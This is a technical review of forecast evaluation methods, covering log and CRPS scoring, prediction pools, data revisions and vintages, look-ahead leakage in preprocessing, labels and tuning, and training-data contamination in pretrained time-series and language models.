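Some forecasters object that rare events dominate the log score. A common alternative is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). If F(x) is the probability that the forecast gives to values up to x, and y is the outcome, then

CRPS = ∫ [F(x) − 1(x ≥ y)]² dx,

where 1(x ≥ y) is 1 if x is at least y and 0 otherwise. Lower is better, and for a single-number forecast the CRPS equals the absolute error.

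The table compares a normal forecast with a Student-t forecast that has five degrees of freedom. Both have mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

| Return, in standard deviations | Log score, normal | Log score, Student-t | CRPS, normal | CRPS, Student-t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.92 | −0.71 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| 1 | −1.42 | −1.58 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| 2 | −2.92 | −3.26 | 1.45 | 1.50 |
| 5 | −13.42 | −7.41 | 4.44 | 4.47 |

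On the five-standard-deviation day, the Student-t forecast's log score is 6.0 higher than the normal forecast's, enough to offset its losses on 38 days with returns of one standard deviation. Both forecasts are centred far from the outcome, so their CRPS is almost the same, though slightly better for the normal.

The two forecasts nevertheless imply very different risks. A move of at least five standard deviations happens about once in 7,000 years of trading under the normal distribution and about once in three years under the Student-t. A bank deciding how much capital to hold needs to know which is closer to the truth, but the CRPS gives little help. The CRPS suits users who care mainly about the usual range of outcomes and don't want one unusual observation to decide the comparison.

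Another argument for the log score is that it depends only on the density at the value that occurred. Geweke and Amisano cite a proof that, apart from rescaling, it is the only score with this property that also rewards forecasters for reporting their true beliefs. But a score with this property gives no credit for a near miss, whereas the CRPS does. A forecast that gives high density to a fall of 4.9% and almost none to a fall of 5% gets a very poor log score if the fall is 5%.

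Scoring forecasts only on days with large losses rewards forecasters who exaggerate the probability of such losses. Suppose falls of more than 3% happen on 1% of days. One forecaster gives them a probability of 1%, and another gives them 5%, with the same distribution of sizes. On every day with such a fall, the second forecaster's log score is 1.61 higher. Goulet Coulombe (2026) mentions this problem, called the "forecaster's dilemma", in *Quantifying the Risk-Return Tradeoff in Forecasting*.

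Diks, Panchenko and van Dijk (2008) developed likelihood-based scores for the tails of a distribution. In the censored version, a forecast receives its usual log score if the outcome is in the tail, and otherwise the logarithm of the probability it gave to an outcome outside the tail. The forecaster who says 5% now loses 0.041 on every ordinary day. These losses outweigh the gain on the rare bad days, so the forecaster scores 0.025 lower per day on average.

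The log score seems the best main criterion for choosing among models of daily returns, because forecasting the risk of extreme days is a large part of their purpose. Recalculating the lead without the most influential days shows how much of it depends on them. This reduced total should not replace the full score, because removing extreme outcomes after the event favours forecasts with thin tails.

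### Combining models instead of choosing one

Mitchell and Hall (2005), in *Evaluating, comparing and combining density forecasts using the KLIC*, use the Kullback–Leibler divergence to combine forecasts as well as to judge them. A linear prediction pool is a weighted average of the models' densities:

p(y) = w₁p₁(y) + … + wₙpₙ(y),

with weights that are not negative and add up to 1. The forecaster chooses the weights that would have given the highest log score in the past. Statisticians call a closely related method stacking, in which the scores usually come from cross-validation.

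An example from Geweke and Amisano shows how a pool of models can outscore each of its members. On two successive days, model A assigns the outcomes densities of 0.4 and 0.4, model B assigns 0.1 and 1.0, and model C assigns 1.0 and 0.1. A has the highest total log score, −1.83, compared with −2.30 for each of the others. An equally weighted pool of B and C has a density of 0.55 on both days and scores −1.20. The best pool of all three models gives A no weight.

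For the S&P 500 returns, the best pool of two models combined EGARCH with the Markov mixture and beat t-GARCH, the best single model, by 37 points. The best pool of all six models beat t-GARCH by 52.7 points, with weights of 0.42 on t-GARCH, 0.32 on EGARCH, 0.26 on the mixture model and zero on the other three. A model's weight is a poor measure of its contribution, since removing the mixture model lowered the pool's log score by 31 points, while removing t-GARCH lowered it by only 16.

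Those weights use the whole test period, so no forecaster could have known them in advance. When Geweke and Amisano recalculated the weights every day from past scores, the lead was still 49.7. Equal weights on the three selected models gave a lead of 51.9, so the exact weights evidently mattered little, though choosing these three also required hindsight.

Bayesian model averaging would not have achieved this, because it weights models by their predictive likelihood. In *Optimal Prediction Pools*, the log score of t-GARCH is 19.1 higher than that of the mixture model, so with equal prior probabilities the mixture model would get a weight of about one in 200 million. Model averaging is a way of finding the true model, on the assumption that it is among the candidates, while a pool can keep several wrong models that are useful at different times.

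Pools also limit how much a single day can lower the log score. If a model has weight w, the pool's density is at least w times that model's density. With three equally weighted models, the pool's log score is therefore at most log 3 (about 1.1) below the best model's score for that day. One member with heavy tails is enough to prevent a score like −54.

Geweke and Durham later pooled models based on three sources of information about volatility. According to UNSW's *improving asset price prediction when all models are false*, the optimal pool's prediction probabilities were 1.47% higher than those of the best single model. If that is a daily average, the pool's lead in log score would be about 3.6 over 250 trading days.

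### Catastrophic forecasts

Goulet Coulombe evaluates forecasts as an investor would evaluate returns. The "return" in each period is a model's gain over a benchmark, which can be measured in log score. The Sharpe ratio divides the average return by its standard deviation. Apart from a scaling factor, it is the same as the Diebold–Mariano statistic when the differences are uncorrelated over time. The Sortino ratio divides the average return by the typical size of the losses alone. Maximum drawdown is the largest drop in the cumulative return from an earlier peak.

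Goulet Coulombe applied these measures to a macroeconomic forecasting exercise from earlier work with colleagues. The two best methods for single-number forecasts, a neural network and BART (which adds up many small decision trees), were almost tied, with Sharpe ratios of 0.85 and 0.97 and identical Sortino ratios of 1.62. When Goulet Coulombe scored their whole distributions by log score, the neural network was clearly better, with larger and steadier gains, and was less prone to catastrophic failures. A method that makes accurate single-number forecasts can therefore still make unsafe probability forecasts.

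The Sortino ratio can still be high for a model whose lead comes from one lucky day. In the earlier example, model A loses slightly on 7,323 days and gains 42 points on one. Its Sharpe ratio is only 0.005, but its Sortino ratio is 0.83, because the large gain raises the average without counting as risk. If A is the benchmark instead, B has a drawdown of 42 points from a single day.

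## Revised economic statistics: leakage through the data

Governments may revise an economic statistic for decades, whereas the S&P 500's closing value for a given day never changes afterwards. In May 1977, official figures showed that US output, adjusted for inflation, had grown at an annual rate of 5.2% in the first quarter. *A Funny Thing Happened on the Way to the Data Bank* (Croushore and Stark, 2000) traces the revisions to that figure. It rose to 7.5% within three months, 8.9% by 1979 and 9.6% after a major revision in late 1980. By early 1986 it had fallen to 5.6%, and in 2000 it stood at 5.0%.

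The first estimate of quarterly U.S. GDP comes out about a month after the quarter ends and is partly a projection. The government revises it over the next two months and then usually every July for about three years, as tax records and census data arrive. Roughly every five years, a benchmark revision also changes definitions and methods. In 1999, for example, the government began counting software bought by businesses as an investment instead of an office expense.

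A rolling-origin test on the latest revised data gives the models numbers that no forecaster had at the time. This is look-ahead leakage, even if every observation in the estimation window is dated before the origin.

### Data vintages

A data vintage is a data set as it stood on a given date. Croushore and Stark, then at the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, reconstructed a vintage for every quarter from November 1965 onwards. If they were unsure when a figure had become public, they left it out until a date by which it had certainly been published. The Philadelphia Fed's *Real-Time Data Set for Macroeconomists* now grows every month and includes separate files of first, second and third releases. ALFRED, an archive at the St. Louis Fed, stores published values with the dates on which they were current.

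At each origin, the evaluator should load the whole history from that date's vintage, because a revision can change old values as well as recent ones. Croushore and Stark compared vintages using a simple model that forecast output growth over the next four quarters from past growth. The model forecast a fall of 3.0% with the data available in May 1975 and a rise of 1.3% with the data available when they did the study. A larger model with seven variables was usually less sensitive to the vintage, but its two forecasts for one quarter of 1976 were 9.9% and 7.9%.

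### When original vintages change the winner

Revisions affect model choice if some models depend on revised variables more than others. McGuckin and Ozyildirim report that Diebold and Rudebusch (1991) found that the US index of leading indicators predicted industrial production on revised data but not in real time. Heij, van Dijk and Groenen (2009) later found that the same kind of indicators could forecast industrial production in real time.

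Agyekum and Obese (2026), in *Forecasting in the Fog*, compared eight models of US inflation on both kinds of data. They refitted the models every month on an expanding window and scored all forecasts against the latest inflation figures. The table shows root mean squared errors, in percentage points, for 204 forecasts twelve months ahead. The Phillips curve predicts inflation from current inflation and unemployment, and the linear regression uses nine predictors. Gradient boosting is a family of tree methods that includes XGBoost.

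| Model | Revised data | Real-time data |
|---|---|---|
| Persistence | 2.144 | 2.141 |
| Phillips curve | 1.938 | 1.936 |
| Linear regression | 1.776 | 2.170 |
| Gradient boosting | 1.451 | 1.304 |

The linear regression's error was 17% lower than persistence's on revised data but slightly higher on real-time data. The first two models' errors hardly changed because these models use only consumer prices and unemployment, which the government revises little. The regression also uses output and a second price index, for personal consumption expenditures (PCE), which changed much more.

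However, the reversal is weak evidence about hindsight. Only one difference between real-time and revised errors was statistically significant, and Agyekum and Obese regard it as a numerical artefact. The real-time data also look faulty. Their largest revision to annual output growth is 15.1 percentage points, whereas the largest Croushore and Stark found was a little over 3.5.

A likely cause is a change of base year. Suppose a price index stands at 110, and a year later prices are 3% higher. If the statistical agency has since moved the base year forward, dividing the whole index by 1.06, the new figure is 106.9. Comparing it with the 110 published a year earlier gives inflation of −2.8% instead of 3%. A later base year lowers a price index but raises output measured in that year's prices, so the false changes should have opposite signs. The average revisions in the study also have opposite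 signs, at +1.4 points for PCE inflation and −1.8 for output growth. Both numbers in a growth rate should come from the same vintage, as *Time-Series Foundation Models That Understand Data Revisions* recommends.

*MACROCAST* (Carriero, Pettenuzzo and Shekhar, 2026) also cites Ghysels and colleagues (2018), who found that economic variables were much worse at predicting bond returns with real-time data than with revised data.

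### Which value counts as the outcome

The evaluator also has to choose which vintage to compare the forecast with. A forecast of 5.5% for the first quarter of 1977 would have missed the first estimate by 0.3 percentage points, the 1979 estimate by 3.4 and the 2000 estimate by 0.5.

The first release suits a trader who will react to the announcement. A value published after a fixed delay is better for someone who wants to know the state of the economy. Carriero and colleagues use the vintage from about six months after the target month, which avoids the noisy first releases and keeps much later revisions out of the forecast error. The latest available value seems the weakest choice for heavily revised series, because statisticians may have redefined the variable since the forecast and the agency has had more time to revise old outcomes than recent ones.

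Whether hindsight helps can depend on which release is being forecast. *Time-Series Foundation Models That Understand Data Revisions* describes an experiment on artificial series in which an autoregression was given either the original history or later, corrected values. With the corrected history, its mean absolute error for values 180 days after publication fell from 0.748 to 0.671, though this could be chance. For first releases, the error rose from 0.979 to 1.173. Reporting errors in these series persisted from month to month, so the uncorrected history helped predict the error in the next first release. Leakage can therefore be present even when using revised data increases the forecast error.

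A fixed delay also applies to the training data. If the outcome is the value 180 days after first publication, a model fitted in December can't be trained on outcomes first published in September. The training set therefore lacks about the most recent half-year of examples.

### Models that allow for revisions

A model could use the revision history, for example by giving new figures less weight than old ones. *Time-Series Foundation Models That Understand Data Revisions* reports that the plain autoregression had a mean absolute error of 1.007 in five further simulations, using 180-day outcomes. Adding revision features to a linear model raised the error to 1.231, probably because there were too few examples for so many inputs. A model based on the assumption that reporting errors fade with time lowered the error to 0.918, but the simulated errors did fade, so this is weak evidence about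 real statistics.

Carriero and colleagues tested a different approach on real vintages. They first train their neural network, also called MACROCAST, on artificial series. At each origin, they estimate standard economic models on that month's vintage, simulate new histories from those models and train the network further on the simulated histories. The extra training takes about nine minutes, so they could repeat it for every vintage from August 1999 to December 2024.

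Across 123 monthly US series, MACROCAST had a lower error than a one-lag autoregression in about 80% of combinations of series and horizon. But the median improvement was only 2.9% one month ahead and 0.5% twelve months ahead. Chronos-2, a much larger pretrained model, improved on the autoregression by 2.3% and 0.4% at those horizons, although its training data may have included some of the outcomes.

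Even this careful design contains some hindsight. Carriero and colleagues acknowledge that the rules for making each series stationary, such as whether to use growth rates, came from earlier work on the full revised sample. The effect is probably small, but later data can easily enter a test through decisions made before it begins.

### Scaling and smoothing the whole series

Future data can also leak into a test while the evaluator prepares the inputs, even if nobody revises the series. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Alpha Disappears*, measured several such leaks by adding them one at a time to an otherwise clean test. Their models ranked shares in large companies, and the trading strategy was to buy the top tenth. The table shows how much each leak added to the Sharpe ratio of a penalised linear regression with a five-day horizon.

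| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Sharpe ratio of the clean test | 0.68 | 0.84 |
| Scaling inputs with the full sample | +0.00 | +0.00 |
| Centred moving windows | +19.43 | +21.70 |
| Buying at the open with the whole day's data | +21.65 | +26.16 |
| Buying at the close with data from that close | −0.03 | −0.16 |

Scaling usually means subtracting a variable's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Computing these from the full sample uses later data, but a linear model can largely cancel the effect by adjusting its coefficients. Leakage is a greater danger for a global model fitted to many series. If the evaluator divides each series by its highest value over the whole period, every series peaks at 1, and the model can learn that a series which has so far reached only 0.75 still has to rise by a third.

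Splitting a series into a trend and fluctuations causes a similar problem, because the estimated trend at the origin depends on later observations. Hewamalage and colleagues warn against smoothing, decomposing or normalising a series before dividing it into training and test data. The remedy is to estimate each step on the training data alone at every origin. *4Cast Lab* (2026), which describes a forecasting application, does this for scaling and filling in missing values in each validation fold.

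A centred moving average leaks future values more directly. Suppose a daily series has the values 10, 12 and 11 up to the origin, followed by 15 and 17. The five-day average centred on the origin is 13, so the five values add up to 65. Subtracting the three known values leaves 32, the sum of the next two days. A model that receives the average and the recent values can learn this subtraction. A trailing average, which uses only the latest five days, avoids the leak but reacts more slowly to changes.

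### Variables that arrive too late

An input can be dated before the forecast and still be unavailable when the forecast is made. Output for the first quarter of 2000 was not published until 27 April, so a forecast made on 31 March could not use it. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, the trader who bought at the opening price already knew the day's high, low, close and volume. This leak raised the Sharpe ratio by more than 5 even for a fixed rule based on past returns, which had no parameters to train.

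Hewamalage and colleagues give a less obvious example. A company makes one-day-ahead forecasts from summaries of the whole day, which are complete only at midnight. If the staff work from nine to five, they don't see a forecast until the morning of the day it covers.

The evaluator should store a publication time with every value and select inputs by that time, not by the period they describe. Because publication delays differ, the economic series available at an origin end in different months. Carriero and colleagues carry the last value forward for series that are one month behind the others and exclude those with longer delays. Variables known in advance, such as holidays, need no such treatment. For weather, the evaluator should use archived forecasts, because the actual temperature on the target day was unknown at the origin.

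### Labels that overlap the test period

A label is the outcome that a training example teaches the model to predict. Suppose each example uses data up to day d, and its label is the return over the next five days. The model makes its first test forecast at the end of day 100, for days 101 to 105.

| Date of training example | Days covered by its label | Label known on day 100? |
|---|---|---|
| 95 | 96–100 | Yes |
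| 96 | 97–101 | No |
| 97 | 98–102 | No |
| 98 | 99–103 | No |
| 99 | 100–104 | No |

All five examples are dated before the origin, but only the first is usable. The label from day 99 shares four of its five days with the test outcome. If daily returns are independent and equally variable, the two five-day returns have a correlation of 0.8. A flexible model with slowly changing inputs may treat days 99 and 100 as nearly identical and repeat the earlier label. It could then appear to explain up to 64% of the variance in unpredictable returns.

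Purging removes the examples from days 96 to 99. That is enough for a test that runs forward in time, but in cross-validation the model may also train on later data. If the test examples run from day 100 to day 119, their labels extend to day 124, so the evaluator must also purge days 120 to 123.

An embargo removes additional training days after the test block. The inputs on day 124, for example, may include the average return over the past 20 days, most of which lie in the test period. A five-day embargo also drops days 124 to 128, so training resumes on day 129. The label determines the length of the purge, unlike that of the gaps discussed for cross-validation, but the evaluator must judge how long the embargo should be. *Learning Financial Networks with High-frequency Trade Data* (2022) removes five days around each test block because both its inputs and its labels cover several days.

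Neural networks often train on short windows cut from a longer series. *Hidden Leaks in Time Series Forecasting* (2025) describes how cutting these windows before splitting the data can put test values into the training set. The evaluator should split the series first and then cut training windows only from the training period. Test windows may still use values from the training period as inputs.

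### Tuning on the scored origins

A model's settings can depend on the test results even when every input and label is free of leakage. In *Signal Simplification Is Not Predictive Simplification*, Lian, Cheng and colleagues (2026) forecast the volatility of five US shares and funds from hourly prices. They tried nine combinations of LSTM network size and price-history length, three of each, with three random starts per combination. For each asset, they chose the combination with the lowest average error over the same rolling test period that they report.

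The chosen LSTMs had a mean squared error of 0.2649, 13% lower than the 0.3049 of a linear model with settings fixed in advance. Lian and colleagues acknowledge that they made the choice retrospectively, which gave the LSTM nine chances to the linear model's one.

How much this helped is unknown, but it probably doesn't explain the whole lead of 0.04. In a rough calculation with nine equally good settings whose scores vary independently and normally, the best would on average look better than it was by about 1.5 standard deviations. To explain the whole lead, the standard deviation would have to be about 0.027, or 10% of the LSTM's error, which seems high for scores averaged over three random starts and some 1,800 forecasts.

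The study's main result is more reliable. Lian and colleagues also trained an LSTM to correct the linear model's errors. This combination had an error of 0.3594 and did worse than the linear model alone on all five assets, even though they tuned it in the same favourable way.

Nested tuning chooses the settings separately at each origin, using only outcomes already known by then. Suppose two settings have these errors:

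| Year | Setting A | Setting B |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 10 | 12 |
| 2022 | 13 | 9 |
| 2023 | 11 | 12 |

Looking back over all three years, the evaluator would choose B, whose average error in 2022 and 2023 was 10.5. A forecaster at the start of 2022 would have chosen A and had an error of 13 that year. By the start of 2023, B had the better record, so the forecaster would have switched to B and had an error of 12. The nested result is the average of these two errors, 12.5. It measures the whole routine of tuning and forecasting that the forecaster would use.

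For the volatility study, a simpler version would remove the bias. Lian and colleagues first fitted their models on 60% of the data. They could have fitted all nine combinations on the first 40%, compared them on the next 20% and used the best one for the rest of the test. Repeating the search at later origins would let the settings adapt, but would take much more computation.

The same rule applies to choosing input variables. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026) cites a study of gene data by Ambroise and McLachlan (2002), in which selecting variables on the full data set before cross-validation severely biased the error estimates.

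### Changing the future

A reader with the code and data can check for many of these leaks at once by changing the data that come after the forecast origin and rerunning the forecast. The forecast should stay exactly the same, because it should not depend on anything that happened later.

1. Choose an origin, fix the random seed and run the whole program, including data preparation and tuning. Save the forecast.
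2. Replace every value published after the origin with something very different, such as 10 times the original. Include later revisions of earlier periods.
3. Run the whole program again from the raw data.
4. Compare the two forecasts. If they differ by more than rounding error, restore the variables one at a time to find the leak.
5. Repeat the test at several other origins, including one just before a refit and one just after.

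In the moving-average example, changing the last value from 17 to 170 raises the centred average from 13 to 43.6 but leaves the trailing average unchanged. Zhang and colleagues ran a similar check on their linear model for 2024. Altering later data affected the version with centred windows but not the clean one. The software for *Time-Series Foundation Models That Understand Data Revisions* includes a test that changes every future revision and confirms that the forecasts and their stated uncertainty stay the same.

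The check requires publication dates. If the evaluator has only today's file, the values before the forecast origin already contain later revisions, and changing the values after the origin will not reveal those revisions. The check also misses settings that a researcher chose by hand after seeing the results, unless the search for settings is part of the program. A pretrained model can pass even if its training data included the true outcomes, because changing the file does not change the model's parameters.

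## Pretrained forecasting models: leakage through the parameters

A time-series foundation model is a large neural network trained once on many series from different fields. Users supply the recent history of their own series, and the model returns a forecast without being fitted again. This is called zero-shot forecasting. Examples include Chronos, TimesFM, Moirai and Lag-Llama.

A backtest of a pretrained model can contain future information even if its inputs do not. Suppose an evaluator asks for a forecast of stock returns in January 2010 and supplies returns only up to December 2009. If the developers trained the model on data up to 2015, its parameters may already reflect what happened in January 2010. *Does Training on Future Data Pay?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to distinguish the end of the input history from the training cutoff, the last date that the training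 data cover. Neither date may fall after the forecast origin.

Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, call the use of inputs that were unavailable at the forecast origin "feature leakage" and the use of training data that were unavailable then "parametric leakage". Loading the right data vintage and preparing the inputs separately at each origin prevent only feature leakage.

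### How training data can overlap with a test

Direct leakage occurs when a model's training data include the test series itself, including the outcomes. Indirect leakage occurs when the training data include related series from the test period. For example, a model trained on German share prices from the Covid crash may have learned something about American prices in the same weeks.

Chen and colleagues use the term "temporal exposure" for any training on data from after the forecast origin. It always counts as look-ahead leakage, but it doesn't always make the forecast more accurate, because the later data may contain nothing useful for the forecast.

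Direct leakage is hard to rule out because developers and evaluators draw on the same public archives. Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models*, traced 401 data sets through the papers on 22 models and found that only 6% had never appeared in any model's training data. Lag-Llama's training data, for example, included Australian electricity demand, which was an unseen test set for Chronos and TimesFM. Comparing data set names is an unreliable way to detect overlap, since one set of electricity readings appears as "Electricity" in two collections and as "ECL" in a third.

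### Annual vintages and stock returns

A model vintage is a version of a model whose training data end at a given date. Chen and colleagues tested annual vintages of five small models, three based on Chronos and two on TimesFM. Other researchers had trained each vintage from scratch on the daily returns of individual companies. The vintages forecast the average monthly return of whole stock markets, above a safe interest rate, over the next one, three, six and twelve months. The test covered the United States and 13 other markets from 2001 onwards.

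For a forecast that starts in 2010, the clean vintage is the one trained on data up to the end of 2009. Chen and colleagues compared its mean squared error with the average for the 2010, 2011 and 2012 vintages, giving each vintage the same input history. For models trained on US companies, the later vintages did worse in 18 of 20 comparisons (five models at four horizons).

The table shows the median change in accuracy from using later vintages, as a percentage of the mean squared error of a historical-average forecast. Positive values mean the later vintages were more accurate. For the other markets, each of the 20 comparisons is a median over 13 countries.

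| Training data | US, median change | US, comparisons improved | Other markets, median change | Other markets, comparisons improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US companies | −5.94 | 2 of 20 | −5.19 | 0 of 20 |
| Companies worldwide | +1.37 | 12 of 20 | −0.16 | 9 of 20 |
| Worldwide, plus factor series | −3.64 | 7 of 20 | +0.35 | 11 of 20 |

Factor series are the returns on groups of shares with a common trait, such as small company size. With worldwide training, later data helped about as often as they hurt. But the clean vintages trained on US companies were the most accurate clean forecasters in 16 of the 20 US comparisons, so worldwide training did not generally produce better forecasts.

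Newer training data does not seem to cause the loss by itself. With US training, moving from the vintage two years before the forecast year to the clean vintage improved US accuracy by 0.72 points on average. Moving one year further, which takes the training data past the origin, reduced accuracy by 5.65 points.

The 20 comparisons all use the same US returns, so they are not independent. In the detailed results for two of the models, eight of 24 estimates were clearly negative and none was clearly positive. Each vintage also comes from a separate training run, so part of any difference between two vintages is due to chance. But nearly every vintage is the clean one for one year and a later one for other years, so a few unlucky runs are unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

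Later vintages are still unsafe to use in a backtest, because they reduce accuracy by different amounts in different models. In forecasts six months ahead, the smallest Chronos model was 17.4% more accurate than the historical average with the clean vintage and 12.8% more accurate with the vintage from one year later. The larger TimesFM model went from 11.7% more accurate to 3.8% less accurate. An evaluator who used the later vintages would reject a TimesFM model that had beaten the historical average when trained only on earlier data.

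### When a revised forecast is better

Let e be the error of the clean forecast, meaning the outcome minus the forecast. Let r be the revision, meaning the later vintage's forecast minus the clean one. The later vintage's error is then e − r, and the reduction in squared error is

e² − (e − r)² = 2er − r².

On average, squared error falls only if

2E[er] > E[r²].

The revision therefore lowers the squared error only if it moves the forecast towards the outcome and is not too large. Suppose the outcome is 3 and the clean forecast is 1, so e is 2. Raising the forecast by 1 reduces the squared error from 4 to 1. Raising it by 5 increases the squared error to 9, although the direction was right. Revisions unrelated to the clean errors only raise the mean squared error, here by E[r²], as with the exchange-rate models that had no predictive power.

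To compare models, Chen and colleagues divide the typical size of the revisions by the typical size of the clean errors, both measured as root mean squares. Call this ratio s. They also calculate an alignment measure,

κ = E[er] / √(E[e²] E[r²]),

which works much like a correlation. Dividing the condition by E[e²] gives 2κs > s², or κ > s/2. For the United States s was 0.273, so κ had to exceed 0.137 for the revisions to help. It was −0.014. For the other markets, κ had to exceed 0.156 and was 0.024. A revision of the US size with no alignment at all adds 0.273², or about 7.5%, to the mean squared error.

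Later training data may have aligned so poorly because the models were trained on daily returns of single companies but forecast monthly returns of whole markets, so little of what they could memorise would directly give the returns they had to forecast. This is only a guess, since the study does not identify what the later vintages learned.

A model that remembers the outcome itself is a very different case. If recall moves the forecast a fraction w of the way to the outcome, then r = we, and squared error falls by a share w(2 − w). Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, derive this for language models and point out how much a partial memory can reduce error. Moving the forecast halfway to the outcome removes 75% of the squared error.

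### Rain gauges in the Chronos training data

Yang, Sehgal and Bayati (2026), in *How much does pretraining contamination help time series foundation models?*, measured the effect of direct leakage on Chronos, a released model. Its training files contain daily rainfall from one group of US gauges but not from neighbouring gauges in the same network. The researchers matched 299 stretches of data from the first group day by day with the training files, and compared them with 300 stretches from the neighbouring gauges. All the data came from 2010 to 2014, and each stretch had 512 days of history and 64 days to forecast.

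Chronos divides the range of possible values into bins and gives each bin a probability. Yang and colleagues scored it by cross-entropy, which is the log score with its sign reversed, so lower is better. They rejected the usual scaled absolute error because about 73% of the days were dry, so the median forecast was almost always zero and models of very different sizes got the same score.

If Chronos had memorized the gauges in its training data, its cross-entropy should be lower on them than on other gauges. It was higher for all four model sizes, apparently because rainfall at those gauges is harder to predict. Five models from other families, whose published training data do not list the gauges, also did worse on them.

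Yang and colleagues then adjusted for difficulty, using a measure that depends only on the rainfall data. For the model with 46 million parameters, cross-entropy was still 3.15 higher on the gauges in the training data, with a 95% interval from −6.46 to 12.89. The lower end of the interval allows an advantage from training of at most 6.46, which is 4.8% of the average cross-entropy of the neighbouring gauges. Across the four model sizes, this limit ranges from 4.8% to 5.2%, or up to 5.7% after allowing for storms that hit several gauges at once.

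An advantage of 5% would not be trivial, because the model would give about 10% more probability to a typical observed value. But this design can reliably detect only a true effect of about 11.5% or more. The study is therefore good evidence against a large benefit from having trained on these gauges, but it can't exclude a small one. It also doesn't measure the benefit of having learned about American weather in general, which both groups share.

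### How many copies a model needs

Yang and colleagues planted rainfall data in a new training set and continued training six models on it to see when leakage would be detectable. They planted some series as exact copies, some as near-duplicates with a correlation of 0.99, and some as blends with another series. They counted a planted series as detectable if the model's fit to it improved significantly more than its fit to series left out of training. The table shows how many exposures this took, up to a maximum of 320.

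| Model | Exact copies | Near-duplicates | Blends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos, 46 million parameters | 20 | Not detected | Not detected |
| Chronos, 709 million parameters | 20 | Not detected | Not detected |
| TimesFM 1.0 | 10 | 40 | 20 |
| TimesFM 2.0 | 10 | 40 | 20 |
| Lag-Llama | 80 | Not detected | 10 only |
| Moirai, small | Not detected | Not detected | Not detected |

In a second run with more frequent checks, the threshold for exact copies fell to eight exposures for the larger Chronos model and nine for TimesFM 1.0. Lag-Llama's result for blends is probably due to chance, because it did not recur at higher doses.

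The researchers estimate that the original Chronos training used each day of a gauge's record about once, far below the thresholds in the table. This helps explain why the rain-gauge comparison found nothing. The planted series also made up 19% of the new training set, and no later training followed to overwrite what the model had learned, so memorising them was probably easier than in ordinary training. TimesFM is more concerning because its developers made several passes over their data and it responded even to blends.

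### Why newer data can't measure the leak

A simpler study would compare the old rainfall data with data recorded after the release of Chronos. Yang and colleagues collected new data from June 2024 onwards, using the same gauges whose data were not in the training files. The 46-million-parameter model's cross-entropy was 10.2 lower on the new data than on the old, although it had trained on neither. This difference is about twice the unadjusted gap between the two groups of gauges. Rainfall patterns had changed enough that a simple statistic could distinguish the two periods without any model.

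An evaluator who compared Chronos's scores on the old training gauges with its scores on the new data would therefore mostly measure a change in the weather. Newer data are still the right test of how well Chronos forecasts now, but the difference in scores doesn't show how much leakage inflated the old ones.

### Why other studies found larger effects

The best-known evidence of a large effect comes from Aksu, Woo and colleagues (2024), in *GIFT-Eval*, a benchmark of 23 data sets with a non-overlapping training collection. They retrained Moirai on that collection and compared it with the original Moirai, whose training data overlapped with the benchmark. According to Meyer and colleagues' summary, the original model's mean absolute percentage error was lower by 8 points at short horizons, 15 at medium ones and 29 at long ones. The average advantage was 4 points for the small model and 34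 for the large one.

Part of this gap may come from a poor retraining run. On one hourly data set at the long horizon, the retrained large model had an error of 169%, compared with 61% for the retrained medium-sized model. Without that comparison for the large model, the average long-horizon gap falls from 29 points to 21. Six pairs of errors also appear twice in the table behind the summary, under two data sets and at different horizons, which looks like a copying mistake. The gap still grows with the horizon whichever copy is removed.

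The retraining test also measures a broader effect than the rain-gauge study does. It removes whole data sets, so the clean model can neither learn the general patterns of that kind of series from them nor memorize their particular values. Yang and colleagues describe the removed data as the benchmark's training portions, which come before the test period, whereas Meyer and colleagues write that the model had been trained on test data. If Yang and colleagues are right, much of the advantage could come from ordinary learning about the same sensors.

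The planting experiment gives a reason to doubt that memory explains the gap, because the small Moirai model showed no trace of exact copies after 320 exposures. The large version might behave differently, but Yang and colleagues could not train it stably enough to find out.

Meyer and colleagues illustrate indirect leakage with an experiment by Rodrigo and Ortiz (2024) on public transport in Madrid. The training data excluded the metro series that the model had to forecast, but training on bus, train and road traffic from the test period still reduced the mean absolute error from 439 to 248 (43%). This is close to the most favourable case for leakage, since nearly all the training series moved with the target.

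Meyer and colleagues made the test harder by mixing seven stock indices with 477 unrelated series. They trained a small model on index data that ended either before the Covid crash or in December 2020, and then forecast the S&P 500 for 2020. Up to 1 May, the average error was 190 index points with the later data and 217 without. The later data helped in eight of ten training runs, and the average gain was about 2.6 times its standard error. After 1 May, the two versions were equally accurate. The gain is probably not an accident of training, but all ten runs concern the same crash.

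These results are compatible with the small limit for rainfall. The neighbouring gauges in that study had recorded many of the same storms as the gauges in the training files, so the comparison removed most of the indirect leakage that the transport and stock-market experiments were designed to create. The effect is likely to exceed 5% for a series that closely follows others in the training data, or for a model trained many times on the same data.

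### Language models that remember the outcome

A language model can learn an outcome from a news report even if its training data contain no table of the series. In July 2020, Kodak's shares rose about 318% in a day after news of a government loan. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025), in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, gave the model Llama-3.3-70B only the company's name, ticker symbol and the date, and asked whether the share price had gone up or down, with "unknown" as a third option. The model assigned a probability of about 0.9999 to "up".

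Gao and colleagues use the total probability of "up" and "down" as a measure of recall, and test whether the model's forecasts from news headlines predict returns better when recall is high. A forecast one step more positive was associated with a next-day return 0.21 percentage points higher, and a one-standard-deviation increase in recall added 0.067 points to this difference. Recall fell almost to zero after the model's training cutoff in December 2023, and its link with forecast accuracy disappeared.

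The fall in recall at the cutoff is strong evidence that the measure captures memory. The link between recall and accuracy also disappears after the cutoff, but this is weaker evidence because recall then hardly varies, which leaves the test little power to detect a link. Before the cutoff, the days that a model remembers may also be days with unusually important news, when headlines would predict returns better even without memory.

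Comparing accuracy before and after the cutoff is simpler but can mislead. *Rethinking Multimodal Time-Series Forecasting Evaluation* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison for 120 series of Google searches. After June 2024, the cutoff of both language models in the test, error rose by 15% for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 12% for DeepSeek-V3. It rose by less than 2% for TimesFM 2.5 and Moirai 2.0, which had not trained on these series, so the later period was not much harder to forecast from the numbers alone.

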